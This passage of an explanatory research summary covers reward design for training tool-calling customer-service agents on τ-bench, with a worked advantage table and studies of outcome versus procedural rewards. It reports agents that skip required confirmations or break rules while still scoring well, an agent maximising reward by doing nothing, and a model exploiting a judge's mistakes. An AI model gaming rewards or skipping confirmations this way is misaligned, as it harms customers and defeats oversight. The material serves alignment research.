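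Here is an illustrative group of four runs of the Davis task, graded first by final state alone and then with 0.5 deducted for a missing confirmation:

| Run | Final-state reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then returns the bottle | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Asks, then returns the bottle | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Returns the bottle without asking | 1 | +0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
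| Asks, then returns the wrong item | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.625 |

The final-state reward reinforces the run without a confirmation just as much as the two compliant runs. If all four runs had reached the gold state, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the group, no matter how many confirmations it had skipped.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this through the variance of the rewards within a group. If a run's reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ scores the path and β sets its weight, then

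Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

When every run succeeds or every run fails, O is constant and only the middle term remains, so the agent can learn only from differences in the path.

Experiments from 2026 support the argument, though none trained a τ-bench agent on both signals. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, a paper on medical tasks with a prescribed procedure, trained a small model on outcomes alone. This raised the model's answer accuracy from 31% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy in calling the right specialist agents from 19% to 11% and worsened its use of evidence.

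Li and Shi trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included verifying a precondition before acting and reading a record before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke rules in nearly every run. Adding a penalty for each violation, a credit for each required step and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour brought violations close to zero while keeping success high. The penalty alone didn't reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

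In a harder test with real shell commands, their method reduced harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per run. The success rates were about equal, at only around 10%, so the test provides little evidence about capable agents. One of the two researchers works at Pine AI, which makes agents that phone companies on a customer's behalf, and the paper reports no test on live calls.

If the only reward signal is a penalty for breaking procedure, an agent can earn a perfect score by doing nothing. Training this way reduced task success to zero in every repetition. A reward that requires every check to pass gives nearly every run a zero early in training, even runs that followed the procedure, because hardly any reach the right result. Li and Shi avoid both problems by scaling the outcome and procedural signals separately and then adding them.

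Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixed reward that gave half its weight to compliance, a quarter to the right answer and a quarter to similarity to a reference sequence of calls. On their full benchmark, the average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and correct answers from 13% to 57%. These gains are relative to the model before training, so they don't show how much the compliance reward contributed. The similarity term also discourages harmless departures from the reference, which is the usual problem with matching a fixed sequence.

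More detailed rewards don't help with procedural compliance if they are based on the final state. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trains agents on τ-bench with a separate reward for each turn. It sets the reward for read-only calls to zero because those calls didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. But success on τ-bench depends on the final database state, which is often the same whether or not the agent does a lookup. An agent trained this way gets no direct credit for checking an order's status before processing a return.

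Training an agent to follow the confirmation rule is harder than training it to do a lookup, because a judge has to decide whether the customer said yes, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened in the PROBE study. Li and Shi therefore advise penalising only concrete actions that a program can verify. To follow that advice, a developer could have simulated customers confirm through a form during training, then test whether the agent still gets confirmation in ordinary conversation.
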